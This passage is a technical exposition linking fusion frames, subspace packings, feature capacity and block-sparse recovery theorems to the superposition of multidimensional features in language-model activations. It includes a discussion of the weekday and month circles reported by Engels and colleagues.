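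With more losses, there is one such overlap term for every pair of missing subspaces. Limiting the damage from the worst pair means making the largest overlap as small as possible, which is exactly the problem of packing subspaces by chordal distance. Kutyniok and colleagues report that Bodmann had earlier studied the worst-case error instead of the average, and found that tight frames do best against several losses when they are equi-isoclinic. The choice between overlap and largest cosine therefore comes up here too, and it depends on whether one cares about average or worst-case error.

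Kutyniok and colleagues also conclude that the best subspace dimension after one loss depends on the ratio of signal to noise. This looks like a slip in the algebra. The derivative of the error with respect to b has the same sign as

(v + n)(n − vA) − Nn(vA + n), where A = Nb/d.

The subspaces can span the space only if A is at least 1. The first product is then at most n² − v² and the second is at least Nn², so the derivative is always negative and larger subspaces give a smaller error in this model.

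### Tightness and equal overlaps

The link to packings comes from a short calculation. Multiply the equation P₁ + … + P_N = A·I by Pⱼ and take traces. The overlaps of subspace j with all the others add up to

(A − 1)b = b(Nb − d)/d.

In a tight fusion frame with equal dimensions, every subspace has the same total overlap with the rest. If the individual overlaps are also equal, each is this total divided by N − 1, which is the simplex floor. Kutyniok and colleagues call such a collection an equi-distance tight fusion frame. In their model, the collections that best withstand lost subspaces are also optimal Grassmannian packings.

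A frame can be tight without having equal overlaps. Another of their examples has 40 planes in eight dimensions with A = 10, so the overlaps of each plane with the others add up to 18. Any two planes are either orthogonal or have an overlap of ⅔, so each plane is orthogonal to 12 of the others and overlaps the remaining 27.

If the dimensions differ, the overlaps of subspace j with the others add up to (A − 1)bⱼ, so larger subspaces have more total overlap. Only a tight collection with equal overlaps can meet the mixed-dimension floor of Bachoc and Ehler. But equal overlaps give every subspace the same total, so the dimensions must also be equal unless all the subspaces are orthogonal. A mix of lines and planes that count equally therefore cannot meet the floor once they have to share dimensions.

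However, Bachoc and Ehler's theorem allows weights, and a weighted mixture can meet the floor. One example in three dimensions combines the xy-plane, with weight √7 − 1 ≈ 1.65, and three lines, each with weight 1. The lines are spaced 120° apart around the z-axis, and each rises at 56.7° from the plane. Every pair of subspaces then overlaps by 0.30, and the weighted projections add up to a multiple of the identity. Unequal weights don't help when all the subspaces have the same dimension, because Bachoc and Ehler show that a tight collection with equal overlaps must then have constant weights.

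### From one signal to a sum of features

In a sensor network, all the subspaces measure the same signal. In superposition, a few active features each contribute a vector from their own subspace, and the stream holds only the sum. *Frames of subspaces and operators* (2007) defines a synthesis operator, which adds up a list of vectors with one from each subspace, and an analysis operator, which turns a vector into the list of its projections onto the subspaces. A sensor network starts with analysis and then uses synthesis to rebuild the signal. In superposition, synthesis comes first and writes the features into the stream, and a tied readout, which reads each feature through its own subspace, then performs analysis.

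This reversal limits which fusion frame results apply to a residual stream. If the frame is tight, adding up all the projections of the stream and dividing by A gives back the stream exactly, but it doesn't show which features produced it. A larger redundancy Nb/d gives the station more measurements of the same signal and a smaller error, whereas in a residual stream it means more features share the same width. If a feature's subspace is lost, no other subspace holds a copy of that feature.

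Results about the projections alone still apply, since they don't depend on what the subspaces are used for. These include the identity for total overlap and the simplex floor. One result about average error also carries over. Suppose k features are active and their values are independent random unit vectors. The expected squared leaks into these features' readouts add up to 1/b times the sum of overlaps over all ordered pairs of active features. The error from lost subspaces contains the same sum, taken over pairs of lost subspaces. Averaged over all choices of k features, the total expected squared leak is smallest when the frame is tight. If the overlaps are also equal, the total is the same for every choice of k features.

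If the features are uncorrelated, have mean zero, and are equally strong and equally frequent, the covariance matrix of the stream is a multiple of S. If the frame is also tight, the activations have the same variance in every direction.

The optimality of tight frames under a tied readout is a modest sort of success, though. Shi and colleagues compare the tied readout with the best untied linear readout for uncorrelated feature values of equal variance. Applied to the Nb coordinates of our features, with variance σ² each, their formulas give a total squared error at a tight frame of

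- σ²·Nb(Nb − d)/d for the tied readout,
- σ²(Nb − d) for the best linear readout.

At Nb = 10d, the tied readout has an error nine times the total variance of the feature values, while the best linear readout has an error of 90% of that variance. The best linear readout is the tied readout divided by ten, so it reduces the error by shrinking every estimate towards zero and doesn't separate the features any better. Making the features rarer leaves these ratios unchanged, as it did for two features on one line, so a decoder must be nonlinear to benefit from sparsity. It could, for example, set small readings to zero or search for the few active subspaces.

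### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

So far the total overlap has been a property of the whole collection. For a single feature, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / ((wᵢ·w₁)² + … + (wᵢ·w_N)²),

where the sum includes the feature itself. (Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality.) A feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1. Each of three vectors at 120° in a plane has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three capacities add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed d. They also give the statistic a statistical meaning: for uncorrelated features of equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature's value and its tied readout.

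A network has a fixed total capacity of d to divide among its features. Scherlis and colleagues find the optimal division for a small model that uses only d quadratic neurons to compute a sum of the squares of N independent features, each weighted by its importance. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature, except those important enough to keep a whole dimension and those too unimportant to get any capacity.

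In the quadratic model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value once its variance is scaled to 1. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. The same is true at exactly 3, except that features tied in importance can share. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share. If a feature is active with probability p and then takes a uniform random value between −a and a, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible once p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 36, and features share when their importance lies between 2/35 (about 6%) of a cutoff and the cutoff itself, which is set so that the capacities add up to d. Networks with a ReLU have different thresholds.

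### A capacity for subspaces

The extension of this statistic to subspaces is a derivation made here, and does not come from the papers above. Define the capacity of a b-dimensional feature as b² divided by its summed overlap with all the subspaces, itself included:

Cᵢ = b² / (tr(PᵢP₁) + … + tr(PᵢP_N)) = b² / tr(PᵢS).

The overlap of a subspace with itself is b, so a feature orthogonal to all others has capacity b. Any overlap with another feature lowers that capacity. For b = 1, the formula reduces to the one Scherlis and colleagues gave for unit vectors.

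The capacities still add up to at most d. To prove this, assume that the subspaces span the whole space, so that S has an inverse. (If they don't, the same argument inside their span gives an even smaller limit.) First, the traces tr(PᵢS⁻¹) add up to

tr(P₁S⁻¹) + … + tr(P_NS⁻¹) = tr(SS⁻¹) = d.

It is then enough to show that Cᵢ ≤ tr(PᵢS⁻¹) for each feature, or equivalently that

tr(PᵢS) × tr(PᵢS⁻¹) ≥ b².

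This is a version of the inequality tr(M)tr(M⁻¹) ≥ b², which holds for every positive definite b×b matrix M. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of S, and let q_m be the squared length of the part of the m-th unit eigenvector that lies in subspace i. Then Σq_m = tr(Pᵢ) = b, and the two traces are Σq_mλ_m and Σq_m/λ_m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their product is at least (Σq_m)² = b². Summing over all features completes the proof, which also works for features of different dimensions, with bᵢ² in place of b².

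Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality only if λ_m is the same for every eigenvector with q_m above zero, which means the subspace lies entirely inside one eigenspace of S. So the capacities add up to exactly d only if this holds for every feature. In that case the collection splits into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal eigenspaces, and each group is a tight fusion frame for its eigenspace. Scherlis and colleagues had proved the same splitting for lines.

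The three planes at 60° in four dimensions have capacity 4/(2 + ½ + ½) = 4/3 each, which adds up to all 4 available dimensions. The xy-plane and the xz-plane overlap by 1, so they also have capacity 4/(2 + 1) = 4/3 each. But their total is 8/3, below the 3 dimensions they span, because each plane contains the shared x-axis and one axis that isn't in the other plane.

Capacity translates directly into interference. Suppose that every other feature is active with probability p and then contributes a random unit vector. The mean squared leak into feature i is

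p(b/Cᵢ − 1).

In a tight frame of equal-dimensional subspaces, every feature has capacity d/N. For 50 active features among four million planes at width 4096, this gives a typical leak of 0.15 radii, the same as before.

Protecting some features completely leaves fewer dimensions for the rest. Giving 1,000 circular features a plane each, with no overlap, takes 2,000 of the 4,096 dimensions and leaves 2,096 for the other features to share. If as many of those are active as before, the typical leak between them rises by about 40%.

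However, a total close to d is weak evidence that the subspaces are well arranged, just as a low average overlap is. Subspaces in random directions reach a total of about d × r/(1 + r), where r = Nb/d, which is two thirds of d at r = 2 and 91% at r = 10. Shi and colleagues add that capacity describes only the geometry of the encoder. It doesn't determine how accurately a decoder can recover a feature or whether the network uses the feature.

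### Toy models that use up their capacity

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) build a theory of toy models on the same operator. They use the sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, which is S for one-dimensional features weighted by their squared lengths. Relabelling the features reorders the rows and columns of the table of all inner products but leaves this sum unchanged.

Their running example puts five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. The operator has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane, where three features share two dimensions, and 2 on the line, where two features share one. Each of the first three features therefore has a capacity of ⅔ and each of the other two has a capacity of ½, for a total of 3.

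For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues measure the share of its squared length in each eigenspace. They prove that if the capacities add up to the full width, every feature lies in a single eigenspace, and its capacity is its squared length divided by that eigenspace's eigenvalue. This is the same splitting into tight groups that Scherlis and colleagues found, and the proof uses the same comparison with S⁻¹ as the subspace version above.

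The newer theory also classifies the shapes inside each group by their symmetries. Eigenvalues and capacities aren't enough to tell these shapes apart. For example, a cube and a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) both place eight features in three dimensions with capacity ⅜ each, although training toy models produces the antiprism. The classification therefore also uses the eigenspaces of the group's table of inner products.

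Real training never fills the budget exactly, so the theorems about nearly full budgets matter more in practice. A feature's allowance is tr(PᵢS⁻¹), the most capacity it could have given S. If the capacities sum to at least 1 − ε of the budget, then features that fall short of their allowance by a fraction τ or more account for at most ε/τ of all allowances. For example, with a 2% shortfall overall, features that miss their allowance by 20% or more can account for at most 10% of the budget. A nearly full budget still does not require clean, separate groups, because a feature spread over eigenvalues within 20% of their midpoint loses at most 4% of its allowance. Both theorems depend only on the weights q_m, so they also hold for subspaces once the weights are divided by b.

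To test the theory, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of the small ReLU networks that Elhage and colleagues had introduced. Each had 1,024 equally important features. The widths ran from 16 to 512, and the probability that a feature is zero ran from 0 to 0.99. Across these settings, the capacities of a network's features added up to nearly its full width. When features were very sparse, the total dropped slightly and some features spread over several eigenspaces. Within a group, a feature's capacity grew in proportion to its squared length, as predicted, and the fit was better when features were less sparse.

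How much of this is due to training depends on the width. By the estimate for random directions, 1,024 unit vectors would reach about 99% of the budget at width 16 but only 67% at width 512, so the results from wide networks are more convincing. Ivanov and colleagues verified saturation only in toy models, which are autoencoders trained to reproduce their own input, whereas a transformer layer also performs other computations.

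Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. The features may belong together, as the days of the week do, or they may be unrelated and never occur at the same time. Seven unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle form a tight frame for their plane. Counted as seven features, they have a capacity of 2/7 each, or 2 in total. Counted as one two-dimensional feature with no outside overlap, the plane also has capacity 2. The frame operator of the seven vectors is 3.5 times the projection onto the plane, whether they represent the days of the week or seven unrelated words that the network has packed into a heptagon. The weights can be enough to identify a plane as a separate group, but telling one circular feature from seven ordinary ones requires data on when the features are active and how later layers use them.

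## Separating a few active subspaces: block-sparse recovery from 2009

When few features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can sometimes remove the interference between them completely. Suppose the decoder knows all N subspaces in advance, and at most k of them contributed to the stream:

x = U₁z₁ + … + U_N z_N, where at most k of the vectors zᵢ are nonzero.

The decoder must find which features are active and what each contributed. In signal processing, this problem is called block-sparse recovery because the Nb numbers in z₁, …, z_N form N blocks, of which only k are nonzero.

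### When x has only one explanation

If the decoder already knew which k features were active, it could find their values by least squares, provided the k subspaces are independent (no nonzero contributions from them cancel). Independent subspaces of dimension b span kb dimensions, so this requires

kb ≤ d.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) state this condition for features that are active together in a neural network. At width 4096, it allows up to 1,365 three-dimensional features to be active at once. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Among the 70 four-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions, some pairs meet it, with kb = 2 × 4 = 8 = d, but share a plane, so their contributions can't be uniquely separated.

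The decoder isn't given the active set, so it also has to rule out every other set. If two different choices of k features produce the same x, their difference is a sum of contributions from at most 2k subspaces that equals zero. So every x has a unique explanation with k active features if and only if any 2k of the subspaces are independent, as Eldar and Mishali (2008) state in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*. With at least 2k features in total, this requires 2kb ≤ d, which halves the limit to 682.

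The three planes at 60° in four dimensions show the difference. Any two of them are independent, so we can always identify a single active plane. With two active planes, least squares would still work if we knew which two they were. But any two of the planes span the whole space, so each of the three pairs can produce every x exactly, and we can't tell from x which pair is active.

The factor of two is needed to guarantee a unique answer for every possible value. If the values vary continuously and no two sets of k subspaces span the same space, the ambiguous values have probability zero, and kb < d can be enough. But this uniqueness is fragile, because two different spans can lie so close together that a little noise makes them indistinguishable.

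A uniqueness guarantee also doesn't provide a way to find the answer. We could try every set of k features, but with 64 active out of a million there are about 10²⁹⁵ sets. Fel and colleagues note that choosing the active blocks is NP-hard in general, so practical decoders need a shortcut.

### Two decoders that avoid the search

One shortcut is to choose the features one at a time. Block orthogonal matching pursuit, from Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, works as follows:

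1. Start with the residual r = x.
2. Compute the tied readout Uᵢᵀr of every feature and select the feature with the longest one.
3. Fit x by least squares using all the features selected so far, and let r be the part that remains unexplained.
4. Repeat from step 2 until nothing remains.

The decoder starts with the tied readout. Once it has identified a feature, it removes that feature's contribution, which also removes the interference the feature caused in all the other readouts.

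The other shortcut is to minimise the total length ‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_N‖ over all explanations of x. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Because the lengths are not squared, the minimum tends to use few blocks. In the example with three planes, a unit vector in the first plane is also the sum of two unit vectors, one from each of the other planes. These explanations have total lengths 1 and 2, so the minimisation correctly picks the single plane.

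Minimisation can succeed even when the active features are not uniquely determined. Eldar and Mishali give an example with three other planes in four dimensions, where two of the planes are active. Any two of the planes span the space, so each of the other two pairs also explains the data, although Eldar and Mishali describe the solution as the only block-sparse one. The method returns the original values because they have the smallest total length. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the individual coordinates, which ignores the blocks, gives a wrong answer on the same data.

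### A guarantee from the largest cosine

Eldar and colleagues prove that both decoders succeed if the subspaces are far enough apart. They define the block coherence μ as the largest singular value of UᵢᵀUⱼ for the worst pair, divided by b. With an orthonormal basis for each subspace, that singular value is the largest cosine δ, so μ = δ/b. Their guarantee for this case is

kb < (1/μ + b)/2.

Substituting δ/b for μ and dividing by b gives

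k < (1/δ + 1)/2.

At each step of the greedy decoder, the residual is a sum of contributions from the k active subspaces. If the longest contribution has length M, that feature's readout has length at least M − (k − 1)δM, because each of the other k − 1 contributions leaks at most δM into it. The readout of an inactive feature has length at most kδM. The decoder therefore selects an active feature whenever 1 − (k − 1)δ > kδ, which is the same condition. Features already selected have a readout of zero after the least-squares fit, so every step finds a new one and the decoder finishes in at most k steps.

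The minimisation has the same threshold. If the contributions of a set of vectors hᵢ cancel and their lengths sum to H, each hᵢ has length at most δ(H − ‖hᵢ‖), and so at most Hδ/(1 + δ). When k < (1/δ + 1)/2, the lengths of any k of them sum to less than H/2. Moving from the true explanation to another therefore adds more length outside the active set than it can remove inside.

The overlap can't replace δ in this guarantee. The 70 subspaces in eight dimensions have the smallest possible largest overlap, but δ = 1, so the condition becomes k < 1. Even a single active feature is ambiguous if its value lies in a plane that its subspace shares with another.

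Even the best packing limits how far this guarantee can go. For large N, δ is at least about √(b/d), so it certifies at most about ½√(d/b) active features. At width 4096 the limits are:

| Feature dimension b | Active features with kb ≤ d | Active features with 2kb ≤ d | Certified by δ at the packing floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 32 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 23 |
| 3 | 1,365 | 682 | 18 |
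| 16 | 256 | 128 | 8 |

The four million planes built from mutually unbiased bases achieve the 23 in the second row. So this theorem gives no guarantee for the example of 50 active circular features, even in a nearly perfect packing.

Knowing the blocks still raises the guarantee from 10 three-dimensional features to 18. If we treated each feature as three separate lines, the same theorem would guarantee recovery of at most 32 active coordinates, enough for only 10 features. The guarantee is much weaker for randomly placed subspaces. Among a million random three-dimensional subspaces at width 4096, the worst pair has a cosine of about 0.13, which guarantees recovery of only four active features.

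### One vector with two explanations

It would be easy to blame these small numbers on a crude proof. However, for some dictionaries (collections of known directions or subspaces) the guarantee is within a factor of two of the truth. Eldar and colleagues show this with an uncertainty relation. Take two orthonormal bases, each divided into blocks of size b, and let δ be the largest cosine between a block of one and a block of the other. If a nonzero vector uses m₁ blocks in the first basis and m₂ in the second, then

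(m₁ + m₂)/2 ≥ √(m₁m₂) ≥ 1/δ.

For the standard basis and the Fourier basis in 4,096 complex dimensions, with b = 1, every cosine between the bases is 1/64. A vector with ones at 64 equally spaced positions and zeros elsewhere attains the bound. It is also a sum of 64 Fourier vectors, so no decoder can determine which 64 features produced it. With fewer than 64 active features, the explanation is always unique, and the coherence guarantee covers the cases up to 32. Replacing the Fourier basis with the Walsh–Hadamard basis, whose entries are all ±1/64, gives a real example.

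For a random dictionary, this kind of coincidence has probability zero as long as 2kb ≤ d, even though the largest cosine is much bigger than 1/64. We can infer little from a single worst pair about how larger groups of subspaces combine, so a stronger theory has to consider many subspaces together.

### The block restricted isometry property

Eldar and Mishali do this with the block restricted isometry property. A collection of subspaces has this property with constant ε for k active features if, whenever at most k of the zᵢ are nonzero,

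(1 − ε)‖z‖² ≤ ‖U₁z₁ + … + U_N z_N‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖z‖²,

where ‖z‖² is the sum of all the squared values. In other words, adding up a few features approximately preserves their combined length. If ε < 1 holds for 2k active features, no two explanations with k features can coincide, since their difference can't add up to zero. If ε < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 for 2k features, minimising the total length recovers every combination of k features exactly.

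The theorem also allows for noise, which matters because a residual stream surely contains things that no list of features covers. If ε = 0.2, the error in z is at most 8.5 times the length of the noise, plus 3.1/√k times the total length of the features beyond the k strongest. Suppose 64 features of unit length are active along with 100 faint ones of length 0.05. The faint ones then add at most 1.9 to the error, while the strong ones have a combined length of 8.

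Checking the property for a given dictionary is generally infeasible, but random subspaces have it with high probability if the width is at least of order

kb + k log(N/k).

The two terms come from counting. For one fixed set of k subspaces, the possible values fill a space of kb dimensions, and a grid fine enough to represent all their directions has about cᵏᵇ points, for some constant c. There are at most (eN/k)ᵏ such sets, so the proof has to control about (eN/k)ᵏ × cᵏᵇ points. The probability that a random dictionary distorts the length at any one point falls exponentially with the width d, so d only has to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of points, which is about k log(eN/k) + kb log c.

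Each active feature therefore needs about log(N/k) dimensions to identify it, plus b more to convey its value. A decoder that treated the coordinates as unrelated would have to identify each of the kb active coordinates separately, which would take about b log(N/k) dimensions per feature.

For k = 64, b = 3 and N = one million, using natural logarithms, the sum is

64 × 3 + 64 × ln(15,625) ≈ 192 + 618 = 810.

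Without the block structure, the same formula for 192 active lines out of three million gives about 2,050. Replacing lines with three-dimensional features raises the sum only from 682 to 810, because most of the width is used to identify which features are active.

### What the constants do to these numbers

An estimate of 810 makes a stream of width 4096 look spacious, but it leaves out the constants. For random Gaussian dictionaries, Eldar and Mishali bound ε for k active features by

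1 + ε ≤ (1 + √(kb/d) + √(2L/d))²,

where L is the logarithm of the number of possible active sets. To guarantee recovery of 64 features, we have to apply this to 128 and get below 0.414, which takes a width of about 137,000. (They also quote a formula that gives about 32,000. It divides by ε where bounds of this type normally divide by ε², and with that change it gives about 77,000.) At width 4096 and with a million three-dimensional features, the Gaussian bound guarantees recovery of just one active feature.

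At this scale the older coherence guarantee does better, if the subspaces are well packed. It covers 64 active features once 1/δ exceeds 127, and a packing at the floor reaches that at a width of about 48,400. The width it requires grows with k², while the width the restricted isometry approach requires grows almost linearly with k, but the latter's constants cancel this advantage in our example. Eldar and Mishali acknowledge that the predictions are pessimistic. When they computed the isometry constants exhaustively for a few small random dictionaries, the constants were usually smaller for block sparsity than for unstructured sparsity.

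Ayaz, Dirksen and Rauhut (2014), in *Uniform recovery of fusion frame structured sparse signals*, show that the growth rate itself can't be improved. If minimising the total length recovers every combination of 4s features, the width must be at least about

0.46 s ln(N/(32s)) + 0.18 sb.

This holds for every arrangement of the subspaces, not just random ones. Its constants are loose as well. For 64 active features in our example, it requires a width of only 64, while the condition 2kb ≤ d already requires 384. The theory therefore determines how the width grows with k, b and N, but leaves a wide gap between the width that is necessary and the width known to be enough.

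### Measuring the same features more than once

Fusion frames came back into the subject with Boufounos, Kutyniok and Rauhut (2009), in *Sparse Recovery from Combined Fusion Frame Measurements*. In their model, the decoder receives several vectors of width d. Each is a sum of the same active contributions, but multiplied by different known coefficients:

yᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢ_N x_N, where xⱼ = Uⱼzⱼ.

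Two features can now differ in their subspaces, their coefficients, or both. For each pair, Boufounos and colleagues multiply the cosine between the two lists of coefficients by the largest cosine between the two subspaces. The largest such product, called the fusion coherence, replaces δ in the condition k < (1/δ + 1)/2. Features with nearly parallel subspaces can therefore be separated if their coefficients are very different. The subspaces may also have different dimensions, so the guarantee covers a mixture of lines and planes.

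The activation at one token is a single measurement in which all the coefficients equal 1, so the fusion coherence is δ and the guarantee is unchanged. If we had more measurements, and the coefficient lists of every pair of features had a cosine of at most ½, the limit for three-dimensional features at width 4096 would rise from 18 to 37. But another token doesn't count as a second measurement, because it generally has other active features, and even a shared feature may have a different value there.

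Ayaz and colleagues study how the angles between subspaces affect the number of measurements. With random coefficients, such as independent signs, it is enough to take a number of vectors of order

(log²k + δk)(b + log N).

A smaller δ (larger angles between the subspaces) therefore helps only while δk is large compared with log²k. For 64 active features at the packing floor, δk is about 1.7 and log²k is about 17, so packing the subspaces better would hardly change the result. The formula is not tight for well-separated subspaces. If they are all orthogonal, one measurement is enough, because projecting it onto each subspace gives the answer, yet the formula still requires several. Ayaz and colleagues suspect that the factor b is unnecessary here, and they leave the gap between their upper and lower bounds open.

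The angles matter less when each measurement is a single number rather than a whole vector. The number of measurements required is then still of order kb + k log(N/k), even if the original subspaces are orthogonal. The same count applies to the stream's width, because each coordinate of the stream is one such measurement. Separating features well in some larger space therefore doesn't reduce the order of the width needed to compress them into the stream.

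### Typical inputs

All the guarantees so far cover the worst combination of features and values. Boufounos and colleagues also analyse a typical case in which the active features have independent Gaussian values. They find that the probability of failure falls exponentially with b, so larger subspaces make recovery easier. Intuitively, a larger subspace gives the decoder more coordinates for recognising a feature.

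However, their theorem doesn't apply to a single activation, because it assumes that the coefficient lists of the active features are linearly independent, which requires at least k measurements. It is also weak for low-dimensional features, because its bound on the failure probability is never below N·e^(−b/4). With a million features, the bound exceeds 1 unless b is above 55.

A rough estimate for a single activation is more encouraging. Suppose 64 of a million randomly placed three-dimensional features are active at width 4096, and their values are independent unit vectors. Inactive features then have readouts with a typical length of about 0.22, and the longest is around 0.69. The readouts of active features average about 1 in length, and the longest is well above that. The greedy decoder would therefore usually pick an active feature at its first step. Each correct choice removes some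 interference and makes the next one easier.

This calculation is about random vectors and doesn't prove anything about networks. Features in real text occur in related groups and vary in strength. Interference could easily hide a weak feature until the decoder has removed the strong ones, and an early mistake could spoil the later steps. Still, worst-case guarantees of 18, four or one active features seem to understate what a decoder can do on ordinary inputs.

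These results don't show that a transformer can read its own stream this well, because both decoders know every subspace in advance and are strongly nonlinear. A single step of the greedy decoder computes a million readouts, which takes about 12 billion multiplications at width 4096. That is more than Llama 3 8B typically uses to process one token through all its layers, and the decoder needs 64 such steps. A layer has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, and Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Interpretability researchers can use slower decoders than a layer can, but they have to learn the subspaces from the activations first.

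## A superposition hypothesis for multidimensional features, 2024

The recovery theorems assume that an activation is a sum of contributions from a few subspaces. In 2024 Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circle, proposed that the activations of language models have this form. They also tried to prove how many such subspaces fit into a layer. Their experiments are good evidence that some features need a plane. Their capacity theorem, however, makes larger subspaces appear to reduce the number that fit much more than they do.

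### Features that don't split into smaller ones

Engels and colleagues define a b-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in b-dimensional space to some of the model's inputs. The feature is active on those inputs. Any two one-dimensional features would pass for a two-dimensional one under this definition, so they add a test. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates makes it one of the following:

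- **Separable:** the coordinates fall into two groups that are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place name might be an example.
- **A mixture:** some of the values lie in a lower-dimensional space and the rest lie outside it. A feature that gives each breed of dog its own direction is a mixture.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A normal distribution is never irreducible, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

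Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (how many bits one coordinate reveals about the other) over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the values that fit in a band around a line, where the band's half-width is a tenth of the values' root-mean-square distance from the line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekday feature in GPT-2 has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 47.5%.

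Nearly half of the weekday feature's values lie close to a single line, so the feature is irreducible only by comparison with other candidates. Seven exact points would fail the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the values if the days are equally common, which makes the feature a mixture. The definition suits features that fill their plane, unlike the seven discrete states that Gupta and colleagues found. Engels and colleagues did see some continuity in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the day before and "very late" moved it towards the day after. They acknowledge that their scores give a possibly subjective degree of reducibility.

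They also considered a definition based on computation instead of statistics. Under that definition, a subspace represents something if replacing its contents with those from another prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. They decided against it because someone has to choose the prompts first, which rules out an automatic search.

### The hypothesis

The multidimensional superposition hypothesis describes activations with the same sum as block-sparse recovery, with many more features than dimensions. Each feature is irreducible, low-dimensional and rarely active, and any two feature subspaces are δ-orthogonal, meaning that the cosine between a vector in one and a vector in the other is at most δ. This hypothesis is stricter than the older one about single directions, because any b-dimensional feature can be written as b one-dimensional features along an orthonormal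 basis, so activations that satisfy the new hypothesis also satisfy the old one.

The hypothesis doesn't specify δ, though its value matters a lot. At δ = 0.2, which the worked examples below use, the coherence guarantee for separating active features holds for at most two at a time.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A dictionary with only two directions for a circle would need both for almost every point. Sparsity instead favours many directions spread around the circle, with only some active at any point. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so a circular feature should appear as a cluster in the dictionary.

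Engels and colleagues link two dictionary directions if their cosine exceeds a threshold T and take the connected groups as clusters. Low cosines between directions in different clusters don't guarantee that the clusters span nearly orthogonal subspaces, though the paper argues that these subspaces are approximately T-orthogonal. For example, take two directions in the xz-plane, 30° on either side of the x-axis, and two in the yz-plane, 30° on either side of the y-axis. The cosine is 0.5 within each pair and ±0.25 between pairs, so a threshold of 0.4 gives two clusters. But both planes contain the z-axis, so the largest cosine between a vector in one and a vector in the other is 1. Clustering can still find good candidates for features, but one has to measure the angles between their subspaces separately.

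### Circles for days and months

Besides the weekday circles, the search found circles for the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the days feature ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a combination of the two scores. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components of a cluster (the directions in which its points vary most). The first component is an intensity that sets the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole feature is perhaps best described as a cone, which needs three dimensions rather than two.

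A model can represent the days of the week or the months of the year as a circle without using that circle to compute its answers. "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" therefore tests models on two tasks, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
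| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. The other two models do no better than chance when the same sums are written as plain modular arithmetic.

For the interventions, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations at the day or month token to a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day or month and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that different day or month. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. When they moved the activation to points all over the plane in layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the angle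 determined which day the model answered.

In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane from the dictionary worked nearly as well as the fitted one on the weekday task. Engels and colleagues measured the score (logit) of the original answer minus that of the new one. This difference averaged −2.58 after an intervention with the fitted plane and −2.01 with the dictionary's plane. In layer 6, the plane fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect (0.03), while the dictionary's plane gave −2.32. This seems to be moderate evidence that the dictionary had found something more stable than a good fit to one layer.

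These experiments support the claim that some features need a plane, but they hardly test the rest of the hypothesis. Because averaging everything outside the plane removes most of the interference that differs between prompts, the experiments don't measure how much overlap the weekday circle tolerates or whether thousands of other subspaces lie around it. Engels and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and were unsure why they had not found more interpretable features of this kind. Such features might be rare or mostly have more than two dimensions, or their clustering or interpretation might have missed them.

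### A lower bound from grouping vectors

The capacity theorem is meant to show that a layer has room for as many subspaces as the hypothesis needs. Engels and colleagues start from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that, for some constant C, a d-dimensional space contains e^(Cdη²) unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are at most η in absolute value. They divide these vectors into groups of b and let each group span a subspace.

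The question is how large the cosine between two such subspaces can be. A unit vector in the span of a group is a weighted sum of the group's b vectors. These are nearly orthogonal, so the squares of the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − bη), and their absolute values add up to at most √(b/(1 − bη)). The inner product of two unit vectors from different groups is a sum of b² terms, each of which is a product of two weights and an inner product no larger than η. It is therefore at most

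bη/(1 − bη).

To keep this below δ, the original vectors need η = δ/(b(1 + δ)). Substituting this into the lemma and absorbing the factor 1 + δ into the constant gives at least

(1/b) × e^(C₁dδ²/b²)

subspaces. The count is exponential in the width, but the exponent shrinks with the square of the feature's dimension.

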